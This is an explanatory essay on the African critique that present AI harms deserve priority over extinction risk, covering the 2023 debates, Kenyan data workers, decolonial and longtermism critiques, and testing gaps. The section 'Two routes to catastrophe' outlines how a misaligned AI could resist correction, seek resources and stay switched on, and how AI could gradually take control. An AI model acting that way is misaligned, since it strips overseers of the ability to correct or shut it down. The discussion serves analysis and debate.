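# The present-harms-first critique of existential AI risk in African AI ethics

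## Terms of the dispute and how it began

In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), proponents of the present-harms-first critique argue that the harms AI already causes, such as labour exploitation, discrimination and the taking of data on unfair terms, deserve priority over the possibility that AI will one day end humanity. They also argue that talk of extinction obscures these present harms. Many African scholars hold some version of this view, while others reply that nobody has to choose between the two concerns.

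On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

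That same month Richard Mathenge, a Kenyan, went public as one of 150 African AI workers who had voted to form a union of content moderators. He and dozens of colleagues at Sama, an outsourcing company, had spent months reading and classifying hate speech and descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT not to reproduce them. Perrigo's profile of Mathenge in *TIME* reports that the work paid less than $2 an hour and quotes him speaking of "serious trauma". In July he and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament, alleging exploitation and underpayment and asking the government to investigate both companies (Musau 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). OpenAI conceded to ITWeb Africa that the work was "challenging" (*OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*).

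Both events involve OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the statement and whose contractor employed Mathenge. The petition, which is about pay and injury in the recent past, does not contradict the statement, which is about systems that nobody had built. The dispute is over which of these concerns should receive attention and money and be addressed in law, and whether one gains at the other's expense.

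### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large, sudden harm that falls short of either outcome. A pandemic that killed many millions of people would be catastrophic but not existential if societies recovered.

Both sides of the debate over existential AI risk use its terms loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that an article by Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on extinction, likewise switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". They propose reserving "existential" for extinction, because the AI debate is mostly about that. The wider definition, which they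 find in the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, also includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and irreversible dystopias. It suits the African debate better, because the loss at issue there is sometimes something other than extinction.

Present harms are harms of any size that AI systems and their supply chains already cause. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) cite the Dutch tax authority, which relied on AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Its demands for repayment pushed them into poverty.

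The most troublesome term is "AI safety", which has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense it means research on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend), misuse, and loss of control of highly capable systems. In the broad sense it means any work to prevent harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) labels the narrow sense "The Catastrophic Conception". To show how easily writers slip into it, the paper cites Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, defines safety broadly, as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes. Even this definition fits Mathenge's case awkwardly, because he was harmed by the making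 of the system, during a stage that ITWeb Africa calls ChatGPT's safety training.

Most research published as AI safety is not about extinction either. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found 28 on catastrophic risk, or 1.3 per cent. None of the 2,182 names Black communities. Harm to Black people in health care, hiring and speech recognition is instead discussed as "bias" in AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI causes to people and groups. This supports the complaint that safety researchers overlook such harm. But it fits poorly with the idea that they overlook it because their papers focus on extinction, since the papers are largely about attacks, outputs and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions). Concern about catastrophe may motivate some of that technical work without being stated, and a count of topics would miss it.

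### Two routes to catastrophe

People could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe even if the AI has no aims of its own. Swoboda and colleagues describe someone who wants to kill on a large scale but lacks the expertise, which AI can supply. Design tools can propose new weapons. Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022 that a system for finding medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known one. Similar methods might yield pathogens that spread faster and resist treatment. Language models can then explain to a non-specialist, step by step, how to produce these weapons, while gene synthesis becomes cheaper and easier to obtain. Together, these developments allow more people to attempt an attack and increase the damage each attempt can do. For humanity to die out, however, a pathogen would also have to reach nearly everyone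 and defeat every response, so misuse is more naturally classed as a catastrophic risk than an existential one.

Loss of control begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. If developers make a similar mistake in giving a capable AI system its goal, the system will have a reason to resist correction. Whatever its goal is, staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping the goal unchanged will help achieve it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. If the system can also improve its own intelligence, and each improvement makes the next one easier, it may come to plan, persuade and find weaknesses far better than the people trying to stop it, making the original mistake permanent. Brauner and Chan describe a slower path, in which competitive pressure leads firms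 and other organisations to gradually replace people with AI systems, until those systems control much of production, management and military force. This path doesn't require a sudden leap in intelligence, a step that a sceptic might dispute.

### The quarrel, from 2020 to 2026

The critique is older than ChatGPT. Angwin recounts that Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-founded the non-profit Black in AI and wrote *Gender Shades*, a study of how often commercial facial analysis fails on women of colour, with Joy Buolamwini. In 2020 Abeba Birhane, and separately Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, published papers connecting AI with colonialism. That December Google forced Gebru out after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed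 a petition against her dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", came out in 2021, and Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns of large-scale risks, published an open letter that cited the paper and asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, DAIR (2023) published a reply by the paper's writers. The reply accepts some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objects that the signatories worry about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and pass over worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. It blames longtermism, the ethical view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Margaret Mitchell, who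 co-wrote the reply, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The extinction statement came two months later and met the same objection within hours. The linguist Emily Bender, also a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", wrote that people should worry about the real harms corporations do, "not abt Skynet", as Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied more carefully the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argue that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believe that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories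 believe that the danger depends on a scientific advance nobody can anticipate, harms already under way should come first. In either case, the three argue, people who use AI recklessly or maliciously will do damage long before a rogue AI can.

The dilemma leaves out a middle position, which Brauner and Chan, who had helped to collect signatures for the statement, took in August. Hinton expected AI to surpass human cognitive abilities broadly within five to twenty years, and they argued that global institutions take about as long to build, so work has to start before the danger is imminent. They also denied that the two concerns compete, since both grow from the same causes: unreliable design, commercial pressure and weak accountability. Two days later Hanna and Bender (2023) published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in *Scientific American*. They dismiss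 extinction as imagined and list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and health care as real harms. They also mention the traumatic labour of labelling data, as the DAIR text had mentioned workers with post-traumatic stress. Both texts refer to these workers only as a group and name none of them.

The camps overlapped more than their rhetoric suggests. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. In June, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting on AI ethics, issued a counter-statement asking policymakers to use the tools that research on algorithmic harm had already produced. According to VentureBeat, this came a few weeks after the extinction statement. More than 250 people signed the counter-statement. The list that FAccT published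 includes Birhane and Gebru, as well as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had signed the extinction statement, and Chan, who had gathered signatures for it.

Governments took up the subject in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada then set up safety institutes, and further summits took place in South Korea in 2024 and France in 2025. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) call for an African institute. When they wrote, no African country had a safety institute, and only 26.8 per cent of the African states they had measurements for showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.

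By 2026 some of the opponents of 2023 were writing together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan as authors. Narayanan was one of the three who had answered Hinton on the day of the statement. Researchers had also begun to study African governments' attitudes to AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) analyses 35 official speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026 and describes a preference for adopting AI over governing it, an attitude that belongs to neither camp. The Kenyan dispute continued, and in December 2025 Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions, reported that Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human-rights violations.

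### Whose scholarship

"African scholarship" is a loose label. It covers researchers who work on the continent, including some of Segun's 24 co-authors, who are at the University of Cape Town, Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana and South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council. It also covers the diaspora, of whom Gebru is the best known. Harris (2023), in *'There was all sorts of toxic behaviour'*, introduces her as Ethiopian-born, and her career has been in the United States. Several of the arguments that African authors use come from people who are not African, including Bender and Hanna. Only two of the affiliations on FAccT's list are in Africa, a Namibian university and the High Court of Kenya, so the counter-statement was nearly as Northern by affiliation as the statement it answered.

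People under this label disagree. Stanford HAI reports that Gebru, speaking at Stanford's Center for African Studies, called exploitation one of the biggest issues in AI and rejected the pursuit of general-purpose systems in favour of working "context by context, community by community". Segun and colleagues include existential risk in their definition of AI safety, call the risks of the most advanced models universal, and want African researchers to take part in the global discussion of them. But they share part of the critique, because they fear that a technical focus among powerful states will draw attention away from social and economic harm. James Manyika, a Google executive born in Zimbabwe, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

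### Four claims

The critique joins four claims that can stand or fall separately:

1. The extinction agenda is Northern, in that it expresses the priorities of people and institutions in the Global North, the richer and mostly industrialised countries.
2. Talk of extinction distracts, in that it reduces attention, money or regulation for present harms.
3. There is good evidence of present harms.
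4. Catastrophic risk from AI is speculative.

An agenda's origin in California is relevant to who sets priorities, but much less relevant to whether the danger it describes is real. To establish that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, one would have to show that those harms would have received more attention without it. The large volume of such talk does not show this. The evidence for present harms also differs in kind. *Gender Shades* reports measured error rates, whereas the Kenyan petition contains allegations and testimony.

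Finally, "speculative" has at least two meanings in this literature. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, judge that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. Lazar and colleagues accept that the advances of 2023 may have made it more likely, but object that it depends on a breakthrough nobody can foresee. Evidence about what AI systems can now do could show that no such breakthrough is needed without showing that extinction is more than extremely unlikely.

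## The critique: extinction risk as a Northern agenda

Critics who call extinction risk a Northern agenda note that its best-known advocates live in California and England, and argue that the advocates' place in the world explains what they fear, what they measure and whom they overlook. The critics do not share a position on extinction itself, so a reader can accept one critic's argument and reject another's. Liz Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) calls the dangers of the most capable AI models "legitimate concerns" that deserve serious attention. Timnit Gebru, in a conversation transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, describes the AI apocalypse and the AI utopia as "two sides of the same coin" and rejects both. Abeba Birhane's essay on algorithmic colonialism does not discuss extinction.

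### Power and the choice of dangers

Birhane, a cognitive scientist, published *Algorithmic Colonisation of Africa* in the journal *SCRIPTed*, and the Kenyan magazine The Elephant reprinted it. She writes that colonial governments took control of societies by force and rearranged them for their own benefit, and that technology companies can get much the same result by controlling the digital systems people depend on. One of her examples is Facebook, which announced in 2016 that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa from satellite images and population data. Without using force, the company took the data and claimed the authority to decide what counts as knowledge of where Africans live. The talk of "connecting the unconnected" that went with such projects reminds Birhane of older colonial promises to save people who were expected to be grateful.

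Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A few Western companies control much of the digital infrastructure that Africans use.
2. Whoever controls the infrastructure decides which problems it addresses, whose values it carries and who profits.
3. These companies pursue profit for distant owners and treat human behaviour as raw material.
4. So Africans should reject this business model and build technology that serves local communities.

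Birhane's conclusion is narrower than the word "colonisation" suggests. She says she is not rejecting AI, or even AI from the West. She praises a machine-learning model that the Kenyan researcher Charity Wayua and her team developed to diagnose cassava disease.

One of Birhane's own examples fits the colonial pattern only in part. She argues that digital lending profits from keeping poor Africans in debt, and names the Kenyan phone company Safaricom, which made $620 million in 2019 and paid it out in dividends. Vodafone, a British company, controlled 40 per cent of the shares, mainly wealthy foreigners held another 25 per cent, and the Kenyan government held the remaining 35 per cent. If these profits are wrong, the Kenyan state shares in the wrong, and an account of foreign domination does not explain why. Birhane partly recognises this when she describes a 2019 technology conference in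 Tangier, where African and foreign enthusiasts alike applauded each new tool and the few people who raised possible harms could hardly make themselves heard.

Extending this argument to extinction risk requires a further premise, that whoever holds power over AI also decides which of its dangers count. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) supply it in *Decolonial AI*. They use "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and they distinguish metropoles, where power is concentrated, from peripheries, which are subject to the metropoles' decisions. They take the 2017 Asilomar principles as an early case. These guidelines concentrated on autonomous weapons and on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people across most mental tasks. Mohamed, Png and Isaac call both issues "critical", but object that the drafters did not notice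 that people in the conflict zones of developing countries would be the first to feel the risks to peace and security, did not separate social safety from technical safety, and did not ask whose values the principles represented.

They also give evidence that poorer countries have little say in such documents. A 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines from around the world found Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America under-represented. That same year India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a G20 declaration on data flows, because they did not find their priorities in it.

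Their most telling case concerns Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that used personal data in election campaigns. It tried out its methods in the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, and chose those countries partly for their weak data-protection laws. Mohamed and colleagues ask why the company's conduct drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies. The comparison is a good one because the conduct stays roughly the same while the location changes. (The three add that the company meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. That order of events suits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted nine months after the American election of 2016.)

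If the powerful choose which dangers to study, they will probably miss some, though the dangers they choose may still be real. Mohamed and colleagues do not suggest otherwise. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, whose head later signed the extinction statement, and their paper warns that "North and South" can reduce real lives to a binary. It is best read as a demand to study more dangers and to give more people a say in choosing them.

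### How a model can pass every test and still do harm

Orembo makes the same demand but pays more attention to how testing works. She leads international engagement at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. In July 2026 she followed the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where Secretary-General António Guterres argued that if countries align their tests and measures of risk, safety will travel with the technology. Orembo objects that the countries had not yet agreed on what safety is. The session dealt with making national frameworks compatible and did not address how to define safety.

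She distinguishes model risk from deployment risk. Model risk concerns what a system is capable of, such as deceiving people, helping with a biological attack or acting without human control. Deployment risk concerns what happens when an institution uses the system on a particular population. Safety institutes, the government bodies that examine new models, mostly measure model risk, for example by checking whether a model will help someone make a weapon or break into a network. But the harm a model does also depends on the language people use with it, the agency that acts on its output and the remedy available to people it fails, all of which can change while the model stays the same. Testing whether a model will help make a weapon would not reveal that a credit-scoring system excludes informal workers from borrowing, or that an automated welfare system stops a payment and offers no appeal.

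Safety rules depend on local conditions in the same way. A transparency report does some good in a country where a regulator reads it, a journalist writes about it and a court can act on it. Orembo argues that the people who write such rules take functioning courts, reliable electricity and formal employment records for granted. Where these are missing, a company can publish the report without any further effect.

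Her premises are that harm arises from the relation between a system, the institution using it and the society around it, that the leading tests examine only the system, and that few countries of the Global South help design those tests. She concludes that officials can certify a model as safe and export it to places where it is dangerous, and that they will have little evidence of the danger because nobody has looked for it. This is the strongest form of the Northern-agenda claim because it doesn't depend on any view about the probability of extinction or anyone's motives, and researchers can check it by running the same model in London and in rural Kenya.

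The distinction is less clear than it looks, though. Orembo cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machines have mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". That is a defect in the model, and a laboratory would find it by testing more languages, which is one of her recommendations. But no test of the model, in any language, would reveal that a welfare system lacks an appeal, and parliaments and courts would have to fix that. Safety institutes could close the gap in languages fairly soon, but it is much less clear that they could, or should, take on the design of welfare law.

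Model risks are also relational in Orembo's sense. A model that helps someone spread a disease will do more damage where hospitals are few. Her premises support this conclusion, though she does not draw it, and it gives African governments a reason to take part in frontier testing. She does want them to take part, and she writes that countries outside the network of institutes deny themselves a share in setting the agenda and the chance to test foreign systems. Since Africa's 54 states could not each maintain a laboratory, she proposes a regional institute under the African Union.

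She calls ordinary deployment harms "existential" because of their "slow violence". Being shut out of credit is not existential in the usual sense, but her argument does not depend on the word. Singh and Vale have examined whether harm to a single region can ever count as existential.

### The ancestry of an idea

Gebru's objection goes deeper, because a longer list from the same authors would not answer it. She developed it with the philosopher Émile Torres, who had belonged to the longtermist movement for years. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Torres's account, transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses us.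 Cosmists hope to colonise and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists train themselves to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good they can, and longtermists apply that aim to the far future.

Torres and Gebru group the seven together because their members and ideas overlap, and because they trace the bundle to eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to perfect humanity through selective breeding. Some of them wanted to go beyond the best possible human, which led them to transhumanism. Gebru had long disliked effective altruism, but says she was surprised by how direct the link to eugenics was. She saw it when she read Ben Goertzel, who named AGI in 2007 and also wrote a cosmist manifesto.

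The paper that came out of this work opens with a point about engineering. According to the abstract, as the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces it, engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but they cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. One can set out the argument like this:

1. Nobody can test AGI for safety, because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do.
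2. Engineers do not normally pursue goals of that kind, so something other than engineering must explain why this one goes unquestioned.
3. The explanation is a set of values that descends from Anglo-American eugenics, and the discriminatory attitudes of the eugenicists are still widespread in the movement to build AGI.
4. The resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

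The last two steps are close to the wording of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In conversation Gebru more bluntly calls the whole thing "a secular religion". She argues that it appeals to billionaires because it gives them the task of saving humanity without requiring them to give up their money or treat their workers better. She recalls that when CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his own. She also contrasts OpenAI's announcements about controlling superintelligence with the state of the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output. TIME reports that one of her institute's research tracks is on poorly paid data workers and the other is on the ideological roots of AGI.

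The obvious objection is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of this fallacy, arguing that by the same reasoning a man would be a eugenicist if his great-great-grandfather had been one. Francis Galton, for example, coined the word "eugenics" and also developed the statistical idea of correlation. Researchers who measure racial bias in algorithms use the statistics he helped to found, and nobody thinks his eugenics discredits their results.

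Gebru and Torres have several answers, some stronger than others. One is that their criticism also covers the movement today, not only its ancestors. Whether discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement is a factual question, and if they do, that is a good reason not to let it write policy for everyone else. Torres notes that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a noted racist. But Torres also says that such attitudes "pop up everywhere" once you start looking for them, and finding examples this way doesn't show how common the attitudes are.

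They could also give another answer, although they do not put it this way. The public case for extinction risk relies heavily on the number of eminent people who believe in it. If those people's social circles would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true, their number is poor evidence. This is a sound reason to consider where a belief came from, but the argument fails in the two most important cases, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Gebru says that neither belonged to the bundle, and Torres remembers that years ago it was a struggle to get either of them to take superintelligence seriously. Gebru attributes Bengio's change of mind to contact with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Hinton's to contact with a former student who co-founded OpenAI, both of them people inside the bundle. She may be right, but people pick up true beliefs from their acquaintances as well as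 false ones.

Torres's best answer does not depend on ancestry. Torres gives three reasons for leaving longtermism. One was reading scholars who were not white men, and the other two are philosophical objections. The first objection is that the arguments in population ethics (the branch of ethics concerned with how many people should exist, and how well off they should be) are much too weak for a movement with influence at the United Nations to rely on. The second is that, historically, people who combine a vision of utopia with the belief that ends justify means have often become violent, because they would accept any harm to achieve it. This has force even with opponents. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in the discussion of *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, complains that Torres and Gebru sometimes say false or misleading things about the movement,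 but concedes that the movement has a problem if its best theories seem to justify atrocity in hypothetical cases and unacceptable risks in reality.

The genetic-fallacy objection therefore shows that an idea's links to eugenics do not make it false, but it leaves much of the criticism of longtermism unanswered. That remaining criticism is not an argument against extinction risk, because the worry about an AI system with a badly specified goal does not depend on any claim about immortality, space or the number of future people. Gebru and Torres's opening premise even lends that worry some support. If nobody can test AGI for safety, then building it is dangerous, and most signatories of the extinction statement would agree. Gebru concludes that engineers should build something else, and anyone who accepts the premise should find that conclusion hard to dismiss.

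### Counting the unborn

In December 2022, five months before the extinction statement, the South African newspaper *Daily Maverick* published Wim Naudé's *Longtermism*, which attacks longtermism on behalf of economic development. Naudé defines longtermism as the view that any existential risk must be eliminated "at all costs", even if that means neglecting poverty and climate change. He teaches at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and is a visiting professor at the University of Johannesburg.

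He bases much of his case on longtermists' own statements. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote, in a passage they later deleted, that one can often ignore an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years when first evaluating it. Another proponent argued that saving a life in a rich country is, other things being equal, substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. Nick Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

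Bostrom's claim equates reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) with saving a hundred billion times a billion lives (10²⁰). For the reduction to be worth that much, the expected number of future lives must be at least 10⁴⁰, since 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁴⁰ = 10²⁰. Torres cites an even larger figure, 10⁵⁸ people in the accessible universe, and compares it with the 1.3 billion who now live in multidimensional poverty. With 10⁴⁰ expected future lives, saving the lives of all 1.3 billion would be worth as much as reducing extinction risk by about 10⁻³¹. Nobody could measure a change that small, or know whether a given project had raised or lowered the risk. Yet by this arithmetic, any project with a plausible story about the far future outranks all development aid. Naudé adopts the term "Pascalian fanaticism" for such reasoning, after Pascal's wager, in which an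 infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the reward is.

From this he infers that longtermists would divert money from aid, and that their view threatens African development because rich and well-connected people hold it. He recommends that the United Nations and the African Union keep longtermists from capturing their policy, that governments act against extreme inequality, and that African states stay out of the excitement about AI.

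The moral part of the argument is good, since a guess multiplied by 10⁴⁰ is a poor basis for deciding whom to help. The factual part is weakly supported, because Naudé shows what some longtermist writings would permit but gives no figures for aid actually diverted. He also attacks the most extreme form of the view. Someone who holds only that the long-term future is one key priority among others can consistently fund malaria nets.

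The argument also does not apply to people who fear for those now living. Suppose that future people count for nothing and that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone within twenty years. The expected loss is still around 80 million lives, many of them African. One may well doubt the 1 per cent, which nobody knows how to establish, but the calculation does not depend on longtermism.

Naudé also cites a 1995 growth model by the economists Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon, which linked concern about existential risk to a society's level of development. Naudé takes the model to show that existential risk will be a concern of rich countries and rich technology elites. Even if that is true, who holds the concern doesn't show whether it is mistaken. If the model is right, Africans should also come to share the concern as their countries prosper.

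Bioethicists have criticised the same arithmetic on other grounds. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by Nancy Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, summarises a longer paper, *AI and the Falling Sky*. They think that catastrophe "sells too well", and that a biased algorithm or a breach of privacy looks trivial next to the end of humanity. As a result, they argue, the people who suffer these harms go unheard, and investors pay philosophers to study hostile superintelligence instead. Jecker and colleagues grant that trillions of future people would count morally, but deny that ethics consists in adding them up. In their view, a broader idea of doing good would start by making sure that people living now can lead "minimally good lives", and by correcting global inequalities of wealth and power.

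Their argument combines a prediction about attention with a principle about justice. The prediction can be tested, and in Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) survey experiments, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, respondents remained much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. The principle is a good reply to longtermism. It holds that nobody may fall below a certain floor for the sake of a larger total, so today's poor may not be sacrificed for a larger future population. But it allows efforts to prevent a disaster that would put everyone below the floor. How much effort that deserves depends on how probable the disaster is, which the five authors do not discuss.

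Much of this criticism, like FAccT's counter-statement, comes from institutions outside Africa. None of the five bioethicists lists an African affiliation on the summary; Caesar Atuire's is Oxford. *Nature*'s editors, whom *Big bang, low bar* quotes, asked readers in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), at the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to turn away from AGI and longtermist abstractions. Northern voices may have dominated both sides of the debate, which supports the complaint about power better than the complaint about extinction.

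### Values that will not go into the sum

Gebru asks why the answer to longtermism has to come from Western philosophy when many peoples have their own traditions of thinking about later generations. Samuel Segun does not discuss extinction in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024), so he does not take up her question directly, but he sets out an ethic that would change it.

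Segun describes Afro-communitarianism as putting relationships at the centre of morality. He prefers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's version, in which an act is right if it honours people's natural capacity to relate harmoniously with others. People who relate in this way see themselves as a "we" (identity) and care for one another's good (solidarity). This capacity also gives people dignity. Kant bases a person's dignity on her ability to reason and govern herself, but Segun thinks it is enough that she can commune with others or that they can commune with her, which is why a baby has dignity. Harming someone means injuring her or degrading this capacity.

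He then argues that companies adopt AI to maximise profit, that this leads them to treat people as means, and that AI in its present form therefore endangers community and dignity. He includes cheap data labelling as an example, because it uses workers' labour without sharing prosperity with them. Sometimes a system also carries over assumptions from elsewhere. In October 2020, Nigerians protesting against police abuses posted photographs and videos on Facebook, whose software flagged them as false and deleted them. Facebook had designed that software to deal with the disinformation that followed the 2016 American election, and need not have meant to silence Nigerians.

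Segun's argument has limits as a statement of *the* African view. He draws only on English-language texts from western, southern and eastern Africa, and he warns against treating African ethics as uniform. He also objects to a particular motive, the pursuit of profit, so his argument might not apply at all to a farmers' cooperative with its own AI system.

Segun holds that an action that degrades people is wrong whatever its net consequences. On that premise, longtermists cannot excuse degrading a data worker today by counting future lives, however many there are. This objection is firmer than Naudé's, which is mostly to the size of the numbers. But it rules out only certain means of preventing catastrophe, not the aim. Extinction would end every relationship, so anyone whose ethics centres on relationships has as much reason to fear it as anyone else. Segun evidently sees no conflict, since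 the African agenda for AI safety that he and his colleagues proposed a year later covers existential risk.

The Global Center on AI Governance, where he works, has published an article that questions the idea of superintelligence itself. It traces the race for AGI to the development policies that followed the Second World War, when Harry Truman declared much of the world "underdeveloped" and prescribed Western science and production. In this account, the pursuit of AGI likewise sets one goal and one measure of progress for everyone. The article also questions that measure, because Western psychologists treated intelligence as abstract reasoning and colonisers used the concept to rank peoples. In Zambia, people understand intelligence to include social responsibility, so a machine that surpassed only the Western benchmark would be unintelligent by their standard.

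This is a persuasive criticism of the goal, because not everyone has reason to want a machine that excels at one culture's idea of cleverness. But it strengthens the case for taking the danger seriously. People who fear loss of control imagine a machine that is extremely good at achieving its aims and has no sense of responsibility to anyone. A Zambian elder who called that machine unintelligent because it lacked responsibility would be identifying the same defect that worries them.

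### Africa as a place to be protected

Some of the sharpest criticism of these arguments comes from writers who sympathise with them. In July 2026, Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, of the EthicsLab at the University of Cape Town, and the political theorist Scott Timcke published *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* in Africa Is a Country. They describe eight "frames" people use to talk about AI on the continent. One is the promise of a renaissance in which Africa skips the factory age, and another is the view of Africa as a market that needs harmonised rules. The vulnerability, anti-colonial and Ubuntu frames bear directly on the critique. Ubuntu is the southern African idea of personhood through community.

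Nyamnjoh and Timcke call the vulnerability frame "ethically indispensable" because it keeps attention on surveillance, bias and weak legal protection. They add that it can cast Africa "chiefly as a site to be protected" and obscure the Africans who contest and shape the technology. Jecker and colleagues come close to this when they write of partnering with "people left behind", a generous phrase that still implies someone else is leading. Birhane and Orembo can better answer this criticism, because Birhane wants young Africans to solve African problems with tools they make themselves, and Orembo says that Africa needs institutions that produce evidence about safety, not only a place in discussions run by others.

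The two authors also have doubts about the other frames. Anti-colonial critics can exaggerate outside control so much that they overlook African agency and differences within Africa. The Kenyan government's stake in Safaricom gives reason to expect this problem. Appeals to Ubuntu can become romantic and add African words to AI ethics without shifting any money or authority to Africans. Segun's paper is open to that criticism because he leaves the question of how to build his values into AI systems to later research.

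None of the eight frames is about extinction or loss of control. The authors chose the frames themselves, but their selection fits the view that this agenda came from elsewhere. It also shows how the critique can narrow the roles open to Africans. The frames present them as workers, citizens, speakers of neglected languages, entrepreneurs and inventors, with no obvious place for an African scientist who wants to find out whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

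## Can harm to one region count as existential?

Orembo calls "slow violence" existential only in passing, but Singh and Vale's whole argument in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* depends on the term. Their essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, argues that AI may already be creating existential-level hazards for Southern populations, equal in magnitude and moral significance to the superintelligence that people usually warn about. If they are right, some present harms are existential risks, so nobody has to choose between the two.

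### From asteroids to call centres

Singh and Vale argue that lesser pressures, acting together over time, can bring down a civilisation. People usually think of existential risk as a single event that wipes out humanity, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. The damage from these combined pressures depends on the society they affect. Many Southern countries came out of colonial rule with weak institutions and thin social protection, and the Northern companies that lead AI development weaken them further by drawing out their resources. AI can therefore be an existential risk for a Southern population without being one for a Northern population, and long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

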